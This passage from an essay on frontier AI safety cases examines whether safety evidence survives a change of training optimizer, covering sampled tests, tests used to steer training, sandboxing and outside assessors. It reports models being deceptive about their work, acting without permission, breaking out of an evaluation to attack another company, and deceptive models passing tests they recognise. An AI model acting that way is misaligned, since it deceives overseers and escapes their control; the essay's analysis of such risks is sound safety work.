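- Evidence about the training data and graders. Developers should review datasets both automatically and by hand, adjust the graders so that they don't reward cheating, and analyse earlier runs.
- Alignment tests, including worst-case stress tests and checks on whether the model recognizes that it is in a test.
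- Plans for containing and monitoring the model, for pausing the run, and for rolling it back.
- An account of the remaining risks, along with dissenting views about what could go wrong.

According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example to generate data or grade other models.

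None of these accounts of the guidelines mentions changes to the optimizer or any other part of the training algorithm. A run with a new optimizer would still need its own documentation, because every frontier reinforcement learning run does. The weak point is the analysis of earlier runs. If those runs used AdamW and the new run uses Muon, someone has to argue that the findings carry over. A reviewer who doesn't ask about the optimizer might never learn that this argument is missing.

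Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later suggested that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Switching optimizers would not trigger a new demonstration if the model stayed on the same side of the threshold, even though two models with similar perplexity can respond quite differently to fine-tuning. Also requiring new evidence after a major change to the training recipe would close this gap.

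### Check the finished model

The most direct solution is to check the trained weights, regardless of how they were produced. If a check shows that the toy model outputs 5 on the input (0, 1), the model exceeds the limit of 4, and we can tell this without knowing that Adam trained it.

For some properties, a check can prove that the property holds. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the largest output the toy model can give is |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 9 for gradient descent's solution and 10 for Adam's. For deeper networks, the simplest method calculates the range of each neuron in turn, but it ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal x and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the method gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors can build up over many layers. More importantly, this kind of proof requires a formula for the property,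 and nobody has one for whether a paragraph of text helps someone build a weapon.

Companies therefore mostly rely on tests, which can work well. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests. It was more often deceptive about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled its release, according to thezvi's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The predecessor's better results would have been a poor predictor of the new model's behavior.

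But tests only cover the kinds of input they sample. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that kind of input is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million requests, we would need about three million tests. Joshua Clymer, a contributor to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, warns of problems too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, but it will fail about ten times a day if it handles a million requests daily.

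Past models also influence which tests engineers think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and later restored limited access. A new optimizer could cause the same problem if it produced failures that nobody had seen under the old one. The existing tests would be equally valid for both models, but they may miss more of the new model's failures.

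Tests also lose value if engineers use them to steer training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticizes a process in which a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model, adjusts the training until most of the tests pass, and then releases the result. If each unsafe snapshot had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is 88%. The tests have become part of the training regime, so passing them is no longer independent evidence of safety. A separate set of tests that never influences training would avoid this.

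Deceptive alignment is the hardest case, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it recognized a test. Behavioural tests can't rule this out by themselves, so a developer has to look inside the model or argue that training was unlikely to produce deception. The second option again depends on what each optimizer tends to find.

OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors combines evidence about training with evidence about the resulting models. In November 2026, the company gave four organizations access to some of its model checkpoints, training data and source code, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will also assess whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether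 their reasoning would reveal it. A change of training method could directly invalidate the finding about incentives. The other findings concern the models themselves, so those assessments would need repeating only because the change would produce a new model.

Engineers can also limit the harm a model could do if every check missed something. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. A training cluster without internet access restricts a model trained with Muon just as it restricts one trained with AdamW. But the protection depends on the model's capabilities, and a better optimizer may produce a more capable model. After its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked another company in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough.

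### Design tool or warning sign?

The five strategies all treat dependence on the optimizer as a problem, but Pascanu and colleagues want to make use of it. They argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed and should also design them to produce solutions with particular properties, such as sparse weights or less forgetting, even if training becomes slower. This is especially attractive for fine-tuning, because engineers can't easily change the architecture of a large pretrained model but can choose how to train it further.

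They consider the objection that it is wrong to build preferences into a system by hand when it could learn them from data. They answer that every training method already has biases, whether or not anyone chose them, so researchers might as well understand and use them. This answer is convincing but limited. Researchers can measure the properties they demonstrate, but nobody knows which optimizer, if any, favours honesty.

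Some AI safety researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson, and treat an experimental result that appears with one optimizer but not another as weak evidence about future systems, which companies may train in ways nobody has tried yet. One worry is that researchers could find an alignment method that works because of how AdamW shapes a model, and an engineer could then unknowingly undo its effect by switching to Muon for a small gain in efficiency.

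Whether a result needs to hold across optimizers depends on its purpose. A claim about how language models in general tend to behave should hold under both AdamW and Muon, and failure under either is strong evidence against it. Success under both is some evidence for the claim, but limited, since a future optimizer could differ from both. A company that only wants one safe model can reasonably use a method that works with a single optimizer, if it also tests the resulting model.

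The company would then have to treat the optimizer as a safety component. An engineer who wanted to change it for a 2% gain in speed would need the same approval as one who wanted to remove a content filter, and the approver would need to know why the company chose that optimizer.
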